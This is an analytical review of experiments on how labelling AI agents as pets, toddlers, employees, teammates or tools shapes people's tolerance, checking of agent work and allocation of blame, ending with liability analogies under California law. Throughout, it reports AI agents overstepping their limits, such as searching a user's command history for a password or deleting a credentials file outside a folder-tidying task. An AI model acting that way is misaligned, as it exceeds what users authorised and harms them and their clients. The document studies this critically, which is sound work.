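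Khadpe and colleagues conclude that people are more tolerant of gaps in a system's knowledge when they expect little of it. As with Aibo, though, their experiment shows only that low expectations make good work more welcome. A competent adult played the "toddler" and found the flights and the hotel, so people who expected a toddler got a much better assistant. The researchers never made the bot fail at its task, so the experiment doesn't show whether low expectations also make bad work more forgivable. They suggest testing failure in future work.

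Comparing a machine to an animal doesn't always lower expectations. In *Great Chain of Agents*, Jung, Qiu and colleagues (2022) paid 341 online workers to classify birds' beaks or look up bird species for a chatbot. The chatbot introduced itself as a dog, a trained professional, a book, an avocado or God, or used no metaphor. The dog opened with "Woof woof" and said it was "super good at finding stuff". The researchers picked a dog because earlier work suggested that people see dogs as both warm and competent. A user who thinks of a guide dog should expect very different things of an agent than one who thinks of an untrained puppy, though both are using the pet frame.

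Workers found the dog more engaging than the book, but the choice of metaphor made no significant difference to their trust. They trusted the dog slightly less than the professional in the beak task (3.48 against 3.72 out of 5) and slightly more in the look-up task (3.70 against 3.45), which looks like chance. The chatbot only handed out the work and didn't make mistakes, so these results don't show whether workers would be more forgiving of a chatbot presented as a dog.

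### Cuteness after a failure

Studies of customer service come closer to measuring forgiveness, because they test how people react when something goes wrong. *Does a cute artificial intelligence assistant soften the blow?* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports seven experiments in which an AI assistant with a cute appearance, voice or way of speaking failed a customer. Cuteness made people more tolerant of the failure. The researchers attribute this partly to expectations about the assistant's performance and partly to tenderness, the feeling that makes people want to look after something small. Tenderness could make people more tolerant even when their expectations are high, and it is consistent with players not wanting to punish Aibo because it was cute.

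Lv and colleagues found that this effect depended on how serious the failure was and on whether the customer was short of time. *Helpful or harmful* reports a similar limit for human-like AI agents, based on three experiments with 526 people. Tolerance of failure rose with human-likeness up to a point and then fell, mainly because people's liking for the agent did the same. This pattern was weaker when the failure was severe. Cuteness may therefore protect an agent best when the user has lost very little, and less after a failure most people would call severe, such as losing the only copy of the credentials for a live system.

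Tolerance also depends on how people see their relationship with the machine. In *Social cognition of humanoid robots on customer tolerance of service failure*, people were less angry with a warm-looking robot than with a competent-looking one after it failed them, and more tolerant of the failure. The difference in tolerance disappeared under "exchange norms", when people saw the relationship as a trade in which they were owed something. Someone who pays monthly for a coding agent probably sees it that way, but someone trying out a free one may not.

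People can also like a machine without thinking it did well. In *Sequential model based on human cognitive processing to robot acceptance*, people judging robots that had made a minor mistake were keener to deal again with a robot whose looks they preferred, but its looks did not significantly affect how much they thought it had contributed to the task. A user might likewise keep using a charming agent that deleted .env.old while knowing what they had lost. That user would count as tolerant in a survey only about whether people would use the agent again, but might not in one about whether it had done a good job.

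### Wrong answers and unauthorised acts

None of these experiments tested how people react to a machine doing something unauthorised. The machines miscounted objects, ignored or misunderstood commands, or failed to provide a service. Aibo's wrong responses come closest to overreach, because the robot sometimes did something nobody had asked for. But nobody had forbidden these actions, and a mistake like singing when told to sit does no damage.

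*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a paper on students' trust in a general-purpose AI agent, points to the same gap in trust research, most of which looks at systems that recommend or inform. When an agent sends an email or changes a file, the user has to judge both whether the result is correct and whether the agent should have acted at all. An experiment on wrong answers covers only the first judgment.

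People who think of an agent as a beginner may excuse clumsy work, but they have less reason to excuse overreach that takes some skill, such as searching the user's command history for a password. They don't expect this of a puppy or a toddler. By the logic of contrast theory, a user who thought of the agent as harmless could be more shocked by the search than one who thought of it as a powerful tool, and might judge it more harshly.

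The opposite is also possible, because people expect puppies and toddlers to go where they shouldn't. An owner who finds a puppy on the sofa isn't surprised, and may not be very cross. If people expect a machine presented as a puppy or a child to overstep as well as to be clumsy, they could be patient with its overreach too. The existing experiments can't settle this, because they mostly measured how capable or friendly people expected a machine to be, not whether they expected it to respect limits.

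No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have presented a language-model agent as a pet or a child and then let it overstep. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a paper on the sustained use of language models, repeats the idea that people forgive errors when they see a system as a social actor capable of "missteps", but it takes this from earlier research on people and machines.

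The older results may not transfer well to such agents. A label shapes expectations most when people know little else about the machine, as when they meet a robot dog for ten minutes. A programmer who uses an agent every day knows roughly what it can do, so calling it a puppy may not change their expectations much. The label might matter more for new users, or after an update that makes the agent behave in unfamiliar ways.

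Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could give several hundred people the same agent to tidy a folder, introducing it to some as a puppy in training and to others as a finished product. For some people in each group, the agent would leave junk behind. For the rest, it would tidy well but delete a file outside its task. If the puppy label softened reactions to the deletion as well as to the junk, it would be making people more tolerant of overreach, not just of incompetence.

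### Keeping an eye on a beginner

Low expectations could also make people stricter. Someone who expects mistakes has good reason to forgive them while taking precautions against more, like a dog owner who forgives a chewed shoe but starts shutting the bedroom door.

The 80 people in Khadpe and colleagues' study who never used the bot provide some support for this. They were asked how likely they were to tolerate the system's errors, which is as close as any of these experiments comes to measuring tolerance in advance. The researchers averaged the answers with those to a question about cooperating with it. The average was 1.65 for the bot described as a toddler and 1.50 for the inexperienced teenager, compared with 2.20 for the shrewd executive and 3.40 for the trained professional. Describing a machine as a beginner therefore seems to make people less tolerant of it before they have seen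 it work.

This is still weak evidence about supervision. The published average doesn't separate tolerating errors from cooperating, and people who didn't want a toddler-like travel agent may have given low answers to every question. No one had to check the bot's work, either. In the study where people did use the bot, the questions about expected usability included whether they would spend too much time correcting it. People who had read about a toddler or a teenager expected the bot to be less usable overall, so they may have been preparing to keep an eye on it. After about 15 minutes of good service, they rated it as more usable than the others did.

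The two predictions may therefore both be right at different times. A user who thinks of a new agent as a puppy might start out wary and check everything. If the agent usually does better than the user expected, that wariness could turn into goodwill. Most runs in the tests by Qu and colleagues involved no overreach, so a user could easily see a dozen good results before the first bad one. By then, the puppy label might make the user less careful. Nobody has tested this, and a ten-minute session with a robot dog is too short to show it.

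An appealing agent might also distract people from its work. Jung and colleagues suggest that their dog may have drawn workers' attention to itself and away from the birds. Their results give this little support, since workers were about as accurate and as fast with the dog as with the book, and their mental effort did not differ significantly. But those workers were doing the task themselves. Someone who only reviews an agent's work can let their attention wander without immediately affecting the result, and may not notice a missing file until they need it.

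## Does calling an agent an employee instead of a tool change how closely people check it?

Many companies present their AI agents as staff, but they rarely advertise them as puppies or toddlers. In summer 2024 the software company Lattice announced AI "employees" that it would onboard, train and manage like human workers, then partly backed down after a public backlash (Rogelberg, 2026, *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*). In a 2025 survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and the Boston Consulting Group, 76% of executives saw AI agents more as coworkers than as tools (cited in Fortune, 2026).

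According to The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), Emma Wiles, who studies AI and work at Boston University, heard two human resources (HR) executives say at a conference that treating agents like real employees raised productivity. Wiles and three researchers from BCG then tested how calling an agent an employee affects the way people supervise it, in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). Of all the experiments on frames, this one comes closest to measuring how carefully people check an agent's work. It doesn't involve overreach, because the supposed AI employee made mistakes in its documents but did nothing outside its task.

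### Three authors for the same documents

In January 2026, 1,261 managers, directors and executives in HR and finance answered a survey about themselves and their firms. About a week later, 857 of them returned for the experiment, and 813 passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. The finance managers read budgets and the HR managers read job descriptions.

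The researchers randomly assigned each manager to be told that the drafts came from an AI tool the manager had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. Both employees supposedly reported to the manager. The documents were the same in all three cases.

The main measure of checking was a score called F1, which combines two others. Recall is the share of the planted errors that a manager caught, and precision is the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors. The formula is

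F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags ten passages, seven of them correctly. Precision is 0.70, recall is 0.35 and F1 is 0.47. Missing errors lowers F1, and so does flagging everything.

Across all the managers, the label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. Average F1 was about 0.48 whether the supposed author was a tool, an AI employee or a human. Most managers missed many errors under every label. Even those who thought they were checking a tool's work caught only 41% of the errors on average, so any effect the label has is on checking that was already patchy.

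Wiles and colleagues then separated managers whose firms already listed AI agents on organisation charts or similar charts from the rest. In the first survey, 23% of managers had said their firms did this. The table shows the estimated effect of saying "AI employee" instead of "AI tool", in percentage points (hundredths for F1).

| Outcome | All managers | No agents on the chart | Agents on the chart |
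|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of review (F1) | −0.4 | +1.5 | −6.9 |
| Share of errors caught (recall) | −0.4 | +1.5 | −7.1 |
| Asked for a further review | +2.6 | −3.1 | +22.1 |
| Accountability managers assigned to themselves | −1.7 | +0.5 | −9.3 |
| Accountability managers assigned to the AI | +3.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 |

In firms with agents on the org chart, F1 fell from 0.44 to about 0.37, a drop of roughly 16%. Requests for further review rose from 50% to about 72%, a relative increase of 44%. The pattern did not appear with the human employee, so the word "employee" alone can't explain it. In the earlier survey, 66% of managers at such firms said they reviewed AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% elsewhere.

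### Passing the buck, or knowing when to ask

Matthew Kropp, the BCG partner on the team, told Rogelberg that managers were "passing the buck". The extra requests for review look better given how the researchers obtained them. The researchers expected most managers to want another review if they had nothing at stake, so they planned two versions of the question, one with a stake and one without. Nearly everyone wanted the review in the version without a stake. In the other version, managers who asked for a second reviewer gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Managers who declined kept the same number of tickets.

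Since the average manager caught fewer than half of the errors, asking someone else to check was usually the right choice. Among managers with agents on the chart, the AI employee label raised the rate of correct choices by about 17 percentage points compared with the tool label. These managers checked less well, but they seem to have known that someone else should look.

Whether overreach is caught then depends largely on the second reviewer. A colleague who takes the time to read the agent's log properly may still notice a missing file, but nobody will find it if that colleague also assumes that checking is somebody else's job. The experiment ended with the request, so it can't show which happens more often.

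Calling an AI agent an employee had little effect on how much authority managers would give it. In the tool group, about 42% recommended giving an assistant like theirs at least some authority to decide without a human. The AI employee label raised that by fewer than six points, which could be chance, while the human employee label raised it by 23. Managers were more willing to delegate decisions to Alex, the human employee, than to ALEX-3, even though both had the same job description.

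### How much weight can the subgroup bear?

News coverage has often reported the subgroup's results as if they applied to everyone. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, wrote that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work supposedly came from an AI employee. BCG's summary of its own staff's *Harvard Business Review* article, *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), gives the same figure and also doesn't mention a subgroup.

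The magazine's 18% figure does not appear in the March draft of the research paper. The draft's 16% figure refers to F1, although the abstract calls it "error catching". The share of errors actually caught fell 7.1 percentage points from 37%, a relative drop of about 19%, and the magazine may have calculated the same drop slightly differently. The 18% almost certainly describes the subgroup, because the summary gives it alongside the subgroup's shifts in accountability, 9 points away from the manager and 8 towards the AI. A retitled version of the paper came out in July. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports the same 16% from that version, and little change for most managers. Krass also reports the overall null result in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*.

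An effect found only in a subgroup deserves less confidence than one found across the whole sample, partly because it rests on fewer people. If 23% of the 813 managers worked at firms with agents on the chart, that is about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each label. The key estimate is the difference between the label's effect at these firms and its effect elsewhere. For F1, this difference is 8.4 points with a standard error of 3.9, so the plausible range is about 1 to 16 points. The equivalent differences for accountability aren't significant at the usual 5% level.

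Researchers who split their data in several ways are also more likely to find an effect by chance. Wiles and colleagues split theirs four ways, by organisation charts, daily use of AI, the technology industry and company size. With four independent splits and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. If the threshold were divided by four, a simple correction, the rise in requests for review would still be statistically significant, but the fall in accuracy would not.

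This matters less if the researchers chose the organisation-chart split before seeing the data. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard et al., 2026), lists the outcomes and the plan to balance the groups by field, frequency of reviewing and use of AI. It doesn't mention organisation charts, and the detailed analysis plan isn't public. The researchers may have had the idea early, since they asked about organisation charts before the experiment and described ALEX-3 as appearing on one, but this doesn't show that they had planned the comparison.

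Their expectation is sensible because "AI employee" describes how people already work at a firm that has given an agent a job title and a place on the organization chart. Managers there can more easily believe that the agent is responsible for its output than managers at a firm that has never treated software as staff, where the term is only a phrase. Wiles told HRD that someone who makes a mistake in a spreadsheet thinks "I made a mistake", but might blame the spreadsheet if they had named it Steve. According to Krass, a manager whose firm had named its agent Kevin described people there asking, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

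Other differences between the firms could still explain the result. Those with agents on the chart were larger, and more of their respondents were ordinary managers rather than directors or executives (43%, compared with 30% elsewhere). Splitting the sample by company size didn't reproduce the pattern, but the researchers report no such test for seniority. Junior managers may defer more readily to anything the firm has officially installed.

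The introductions also differed by more than the label. Finance managers in the tool group read that they had drafted the budgets themselves, with a tool they had "recently started using". Those in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3, which had been on the team for six months, had drafted them. People may reasonably check a new tool more closely than a colleague of six months, so part of the effect could come from familiarity, or from being told who did the drafting.

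All of Wiles's co-authors on the draft work for the research institute of BCG, which advises companies on adopting AI, so a finding that companies need to manage their agents carefully suits its business. Still, the draft reports the null result prominently, when a team set on promoting a conclusion could have played it down. The experiment gives fairly good reason to suspect that an established employee label weakens checking, but very little reason to think that the word does so everywhere.

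### What "teammate" does

Other research on workplace labels mostly measures attitudes. *What's in a Name*, published in the journal *Human Factors* in June 2026, reports three studies comparing "teammate" with less collaborative roles. It proposes that the label works through mind perception, meaning how far people believe that something can plan and act, and how far they believe it can feel.

The first study surveyed 751 American employees who used AI at least weekly. Those who saw their AI as a teammate attributed more of a mind to it and were more accepting of it, for example by finding it more useful or trusting it more. A survey can't show whether people warm to an AI because they think of it as a teammate, or start thinking of it as a teammate because it has served them well.

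The other two were experiments in which people read about an AI with a label that the researchers had chosen. One compared "teammate" with "support", for both AI and human colleagues, and the other compared "teammate" with "tool". Again "teammate" increased mind perception. But once the researchers accounted for that increase, the label lowered some measures of acceptance. The two effects add up like this:

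total effect of the label = a × b + c

Here a is how much the label raises mind perception, b is how much acceptance rises with mind perception, and c is the label's effect on acceptance through everything else. With invented numbers, if a is 0.5, b is 0.6 and c is −0.2, the total effect is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.1. The label raises acceptance by 0.3 by making the AI seem more capable of thought, but its other effects lower acceptance by 0.2, perhaps because people find the word false or resent it. Researchers who measured only the total might conclude that the label hardly matters.

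*Working With AI* (Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues) also shows the difference between seeing an AI as a teammate and hearing it called one. In one experiment, 217 people were asked to imagine working with an AI as either a teammate or a tool. Those who perceived it as a teammate felt that their team was more cohesive. In another, 778 people worked with a commercial language model in real time, and they trusted it more when it was presented as a teammate than as a tool. A label may have more effect when people can talk to the system than when they read about it.

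None of this shows that people who accept an AI teammate also accept its overreach. Trust could lead a user to skim the log of an agent's actions, but participants in the studies had no log to skim. Mind perception could even make people stricter, since a user who believes that an agent can plan may suspect that it deleted a file on purpose. Wiles and colleagues measured checking and the teammate studies measured mind perception, but none measured both, so the link between the two is a guess.

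### Why manage an agent like an employee?

Some reasons for treating agents as staff are practical and unrelated to making them likeable. Companies have long experience of giving work to people they can't watch constantly. They write down what the job covers, limit what the person can sign, and check results on a schedule, but many users of agents do none of these things.

Wiles and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented agent called Heath Ledger, which handles a finance department's invoices. It can match an invoice to an order, ask for missing paperwork and schedule a payment, but a human must approve the payment before it is made. Its job description therefore also defines the scope of its authority. If Heath Ledger released a payment by itself, everyone in the department would recognise the overreach. Overreach would be harder to recognise if an agent were asked to "tidy up"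 a folder.

Software companies sell products that treat agents like employees. PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight* describes OpenAI's Frontier, a platform that gives each agent its own identity and defined permissions, much as personnel systems do for staff. It also describes a proposed job of "agent manager", which would involve setting performance measures and auditing agents' decisions. Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* (2026) finds that many of Anthropic's lessons from building a research agent resemble classic management advice, including the importance of delegating well. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) considers another management question, how many agents one expert can oversee without getting tired and missing too much. Someone who thinks of agents as tools might never ask this, because people don't usually think of tools such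 as spreadsheets as needing supervision.

But people who delegate to staff also leave things unsaid. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes management by delegation, in which the manager sets the goals and constraints and the employee decides how to reach the goals. The approach needs skilled staff, regular feedback and some autonomy. Coding agents often overreach when they choose how to reach a goal. The agent that searched a user's command history for a database password was pursuing the right goal by a method it had chosen itself. A human employee usually knows without a written rule that a colleague's passwords are off limits, but a manager who assumes the same of an agent leaves out a necessary constraint.

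Employees also earn wider authority over time. The Kenan Institute's list of questions for firms with an "AI employee" includes one on "advancement", or expanding the decisions that it makes. A firm can reasonably promote a person whose judgment it has watched for years. An agent's good record is less informative, because the developer can replace the underlying model with one that behaves differently under the same name and job title.

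Another objection is that a firm can discipline Alex, and Alex knows it, but it can't make ALEX-3 answer for a mistake. It can switch ALEX-3 off or take away its permissions. Wiles and colleagues call the result an accountability wedge, in which managers feel that the AI is responsible but only humans and their organisations can bear the penalty. They quote one manager who said that nobody would deny an AI its bonus, yet a mistake was "not on you as a human". Courts or the public might not agree.

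The label may also upset the people who work alongside the agent. Alexandra Harris-Watson, a psychologist at Purdue University, warns that calling AI a teammate could leave staff feeling devalued and less committed. Rogelberg reports that managers in the AI employee group were 7% more worried about losing their jobs to AI. But according to the March draft, the label had no significant effect on job worries in the experiment. In the survey, managers whose leaders spoke of AI as a teammate or employee did report more worry, and less trust in how their firm would use AI. The leaders' language could be the cause, or firms that plan to replace people may be more likely to talk this way.

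Most of the benefits of treating an agent as an employee come from practices that don't require calling it one. A firm can restrict a tool's permissions, audit it every month and name the person who answers for it. Wiles and colleagues recommend an accountable human owner for each agent and minimum standards for reviewing high-stakes work. Kropp told Rogelberg that firms may still name their agents or put them on the org chart, as long as they manage the resulting change in behaviour. That seems right, though the name then adds little except a risk.

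### What nobody expects of a tool

Calling agents tools may help people catch errors, such as a wrong total in a budget, but it may be less useful for noticing overreach. In the experiment, managers who thought they had used a tool assigned 59% of the accountability to themselves, and Wiles and colleagues suggest that tool users check carefully because the work feels like their own.

People check a tool for faults in what it was supposed to produce. A finance manager looks for errors in a spreadsheet and doesn't check whether it did anything else. Ordinary tools can break or be misused, but they don't take on extra work. Someone who thinks of an agent as a tool could read every line of code it wrote and never look at what else it did on the machine. In the folder case, this user would check only that the junk was gone.

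The tool frame can also keep users from recognising overreach when they see its effects. A user who assumes that a tool does only what its user makes it do will conclude that a deleted credentials file resulted from a badly worded request. They blame themselves, rewrite the request and report nothing, although the agent went beyond anything a reasonable person would have authorised. People are familiar with the idea of an employee exceeding their authority, and most workplaces have a procedure for it, but there is no everyday equivalent for tools.

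This blind spot is a conjecture, and no published experiment appears to have tested it. The planted errors in Wiles and colleagues' study were all in the documents managers had to review, where a careful tool user would look. A variant of the study could give managers a sound budget and a log showing that its author had also opened the payroll files. Managers who thought they were checking a tool might then miss more than those who thought they were checking an employee.

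## Who gets the blame when an agent is seen as a pet, a tool, an employee or a child?

When a dog digs up a neighbour's flower bed, the neighbour complains to its owner. If a hired gardener does it, the neighbour may blame the gardener, the firm that sent them, or both. If a robot mower does it, the manufacturer may be at fault too. People who think of an AI agent as a pet, an employee or a tool might likewise disagree about who to blame when it deletes a file. Psychologists have tested part of this idea, mostly by comparing tools or people with machines of varying independence. None of the experiments below described the same AI system as a pet to some participants and as something else to others.

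### The artist and the technologist

In October 2018 Christie's sold a portrait for $432,500 after advertising it as "created by an artificial intelligence". Obvious, a Parisian art collective, had selected, printed and sold the picture. It kept all the money, though it seems to have reused, with few changes, code written by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) based two studies on the sale in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*

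In the first, participants read about an AI system that produced a picture. Some read that the picture sold at a prestigious auction, and others that it broke copyright law and led to a fine. Participants who scored above the median for seeing the system as human-like assigned it more of the responsibility (an average rating of 4.75, compared with 3.03 for the rest). This link was stronger when the story ended in a fine.

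The second study tested whether a description could cause such a difference. It had about 320 participants, an estimate based on the published statistics. Some read that a human artist had used the AI as a tool, and others read that the AI was an artist that acted independently. Those who read the second description assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. They also gave the artist a smaller share and the technologist a larger one when dividing a $400,000 award or fine among the humans. Both groups still held the artist the most accountable of the humans.

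An artist who uses an AI system is roughly like an agent's user, and the technologist is like its developer. If the result applies to agents, describing an agent as acting by itself would shift some blame from the user to the developer. Critics of such language usually fear instead that it excuses every human involved. But the two stories differed in what the AI did as well as in how they described it. Participants who read that the AI had done more of the work had good reason to hold the artist less responsible.

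Shifting responsibility for an act doesn't necessarily make people more accepting of it, but it did in a study by Gill that Epstein and colleagues cite. People thought it more permissible for a self-driving car to harm a pedestrian than for a human driver, because they held the car responsible. A user who thinks "the agent did it" might similarly mind the deletion less. But Gill compared a machine with a human rather than two descriptions of the same machine.

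### Punishing something that can't suffer

Many people want to punish machines even though they doubt it would do any good. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) asked 3,315 Americans about a legal offence in medicine or war. The offender was randomly assigned to be an AI program, a robot or a human, either supervised by a human or completely autonomous. The table shows average answers on a four-point scale from 0 to 3.

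| Judgment | AI program or robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the harm | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserves punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Aware of the action | 0.54 | 1.92 |

On a scale from −2 to 2, people doubted that punishing a machine would deter it (−0.75) or give it what it deserved (−0.89). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need in order to pay damages. A smaller survey of 244 people, chosen to match the population, gave similar results.

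People thought that a machine could learn from its wrongdoing (0.55), much as someone who scolds a puppy expects it to learn. But this belief was unrelated to how much punishment they wanted (r = −0.02), while belief in deterrence and in retribution each went with wanting more (r = 0.34 and 0.28). The wish to punish an AI system therefore seems to have little to do with training it, at least for people reading about a serious offence.

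When the machine was described as autonomous rather than supervised, people held its human supervisor less responsible, and held the machine and other parties, such as its manufacturer, more responsible. This resembles the shift from artist to technologist, though the effect of autonomy on blame for the machine was small. The lower blame for the supervisor also makes sense, since a supervisor has more chance to stop a machine that works under supervision. Earlier experiments on robots don't all agree. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) describes one by Furlough and colleagues in which people blamed a robot almost as much as a human if it was autonomous, and about as much as the surroundings if it wasn't. It also describes another in which people gave more responsibility to partners that seemed less capable of acting for themselves.

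### Less blame after more harm

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 people a story in which "Jarvis" used a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that makes its own decisions. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or didn't, and either a dry season made many people ill or heavy rain prevented any harm. Each of the 12 versions had roughly 43 readers.

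What Jarvis knew mattered far more for blame than what kind of agent Jarvis was. Knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, compared with 4% for the type of agent. Participants were about as willing to say that the robot "knew" what would happen as to say that the human did, even when they could choose the more cautious phrase "had information".

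When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company. They also blamed it less than a robot whose fertiliser had harmed nobody. Stuart and Kneer call this second difference the inverse outcome effect, because bad outcomes usually increase blame. The difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = .047) and not significant when it didn't (p = .078), so the comparison needs repeating with more people.

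The paper's preferred explanation is that real harm leads people to look for a human who can answer for it. The experiment can't confirm this because it asked only about Jarvis, so participants couldn't blame the robot's maker or the farming company. The experiment does show why low blame is a poor measure of tolerance. Participants judged the act about equally wrong whoever did it, so those who blamed the robot less were not generally excusing what it had done.

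The effect would matter if an agent learned from its users' reactions, as the virtual dogs did. An agent that received milder criticism after causing damage than after a lucky escape could learn to take more risks. Stuart and Kneer raise this possibility for robots that learn from blame.

### About as responsible as a cat

People place AI systems among the animals when rating how responsible different things are. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 Americans rated 14 AI systems and 12 other things, from a rock to an adult human. Each person saw 13 of the 26, with a picture and a two-sentence description. The study's moral agency score averaged two answers, each from 0 to 100: how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person, and how far it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome.

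An adult human scored 94 and a plate scored 9. Tesla's self-driving car scored 55, the highest of any AI system and not significantly different from a chimpanzee's score. There was also no significant difference between ChatGPT and a cat, between the game-playing program AlphaZero and a chicken, or between the robot vacuum cleaner Roomba, at 23, and a crab. A corporation scored well above every AI system.

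The study also included Jennie, a robot puppy that provides companionship. Of the 14 AI systems, people rated Jennie the least able to plan and control itself (22 out of 100) and the most able to feel (17), and they gave it the most moral concern. The self-driving car scored moderately higher than Jennie on moral agency. People may therefore sympathize with a puppy-like machine without holding it very responsible, as they tend to do with real puppies.

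An animal's body doesn't always have this effect. Wysa, a mental-health chatbot with the body of a cartoon penguin, was among the AI systems seen as having the most moral agency, above ChatGPT and every animal except the chimpanzee. What a machine does for people may matter more than whether it looks like an animal. Participants didn't see a machine do anything wrong and weren't asked about owners or makers, so if people hold Jennie less responsible, we can't tell whether they would blame its manufacturer instead or assign less blame overall.

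### Darling's case for the animal comparison

Kate Darling, a robot ethicist at the MIT Media Lab, argues in her 2021 book *The New Breed* that comparing robots to animals would help people assign responsibility better. People usually compare robots to humans, which makes it natural to blame the robot when it causes harm. But people have lived for thousands of years with animals that act on their own, sometimes unpredictably, and aren't morally responsible for what they do. Someone who sees robots the same way will ask who built the robot, who released it and what they could have done to prevent the harm.

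Europeans once put animals on trial. In 1386 a court in Falaise, in Normandy, had a sow executed for killing a child. Modern courts hold the owner responsible instead. A court in England can still order a dangerous dog to be put down, but it does so to protect people, not to punish the dog.

If Darling is right, people who see an agent as an animal will be *less* tolerant of the humans behind it. This prediction and the worry that a pet comparison excuses overreach could both be true, because a neighbour can forgive a dog and still expect its owner to pay for the flowers it ruined. The comparison does harm only if people forgive the owner along with the dog, as when an owner laughs off a bite by saying the dog is "only a puppy".

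The experiments give Darling mixed support. If Stuart and Kneer's explanation is right, people already look past a robot to the humans responsible when somebody gets hurt. But participants in Lima and colleagues' study wanted to punish machines they believed were barely aware of their actions, so denying a machine a mind doesn't remove the wish to punish it. And in Epstein and colleagues' second study, participants held the technologist more responsible when the system was described as more human-like. Darling's argument predicts that this description would draw attention away from the people who built the system.

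A more serious objection is that a dog has an owner but no maker. Breeders choose which dogs to mate, but nobody designed the dog, chose everything it learned from or decided which doors it could open, and nobody can inspect how it came to be the way it is. An agent's developer chose its training methods and default permissions, and keeps records of both. The animal comparison puts the blame on the owner, and the nearest thing to an owner is the user, who usually knows least about how the agent was built. Darling also wants makers to answer for their robots, but the comparison with animals gives little reason why they should. The tool comparison gives a better one, which is that robots are manufactured products.

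Owners can also get to know a dog's temper over several years, whereas an update can change an agent overnight. If users were liable for agents as owners are for dogs, they would be held responsible for risks they had little chance to learn about.

The end of animal trials is also a less clear precedent than it seems. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) mentions the deodand, a medieval rule that treated things and animals that had caused harm as if they were responsible. In England, the owner had to forfeit the object or its value to the Crown. Parliament abolished the rule in 1846, after juries had begun to impose deodands on locomotives that killed people. The railway companies had to pay, so formally blaming the engine also punished its owner.

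### Four liability rules and one deleted file

Each comparison also has a legal counterpart. Alexander and colleagues explain that legal systems divide the world into subjects, which have rights and duties, and objects, which have neither. Every legislature or court that has decided the question has classed AI systems as objects. When an object does damage, courts either hold a person responsible or treat the event as an accident. The rules for employees and children therefore don't apply directly to agents, but they show what each comparison would mean if a court adopted it.

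Suppose a freelance programmer in California asks an agent to tidy a client's folder. The agent deletes .env.old, which holds the only copy of the credentials for the client's live system, and the client spends $20,000 getting the system running again. The table applies California's rules by analogy.

| Comparison | Who would pay | What the client would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Pet | The programmer, as owner | The agent had an unusually dangerous tendency, and the programmer knew or should have known about it |
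| Tool | The developer, as manufacturer | A defect in the agent caused a kind of damage that product law covers |
| Employee | The programmer, as employer | The agent was careless while doing its job |
| Child | The programmer, as parent | The programmer knew about a risky habit and failed to take reasonable care, or the agent misbehaved wilfully |

This example depends on the loss falling on a client. If the programmer had lost their own credentials, the rules for pets, employees and children would offer nothing, because the programmer would have to pay for their own loss. Only product liability would give them someone else to claim from.

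**Pets.** In California, as in most of the United States, an owner who knows that a domestic animal has a dangerous tendency is strictly liable for the harm that tendency causes, which means the owner pays even after taking every reasonable precaution. A California statute also makes dog owners liable for bites, though only bites to people, even if the dog had never shown any sign of viciousness. For wild animals such as tigers, the victim doesn't have to prove that the owner knew of any danger.

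Under the ordinary rule, the client's case would depend on the agent's history. The client would have a strong claim if the agent had deleted the wrong files a week earlier and the programmer had noticed, but the programmer might escape liability if this was the first time. The client could answer that the programmer should have known, since published tests had found overreach in more than a quarter of runs for one combination of product and model. The programmer could reply that the rule requires an *unusually* dangerous tendency, and that many agents overreach. That defence gets stronger as overreach becomes more common, unless a court decides to treat agents like wild animals, such as tigers, rather than domestic ones, such as dogs.

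**Tools.** A California manufacturer is strictly liable for harm from a defective product. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the victim shows that the design caused the harm, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The client would argue that a permission prompt before every deletion would have prevented the loss at little cost.

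Under the first test, comparisons could themselves have a legal effect. If everyone expects an agent to behave like a half-trained puppy, it may be at least as safe as an ordinary consumer expects. A developer that encourages this comparison could strengthen its own defence, although a court might disapprove.

The client would also have to persuade a court that software is a product, which American courts haven't settled. California doesn't allow strict product liability claims for purely financial losses, so a deleted file would have to count as damaged property. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products released after 9 December 2026, does cover software. It compensates individuals for destroyed data, but not for data used professionally, so it might help a hobbyist who lost the credentials for a personal website, but not this client.

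**Employees.** An employer in California pays for harm that an employee carelessly causes in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The employer is usually liable even if it had forbidden what the employee did, as long as the act was a foreseeable part of the work. Deleting the wrong file is a foreseeable risk of asking somebody to tidy a folder, so the programmer would probably have to pay. An action can therefore be overreach, because the user never authorised it, and still fall within the scope of employment.

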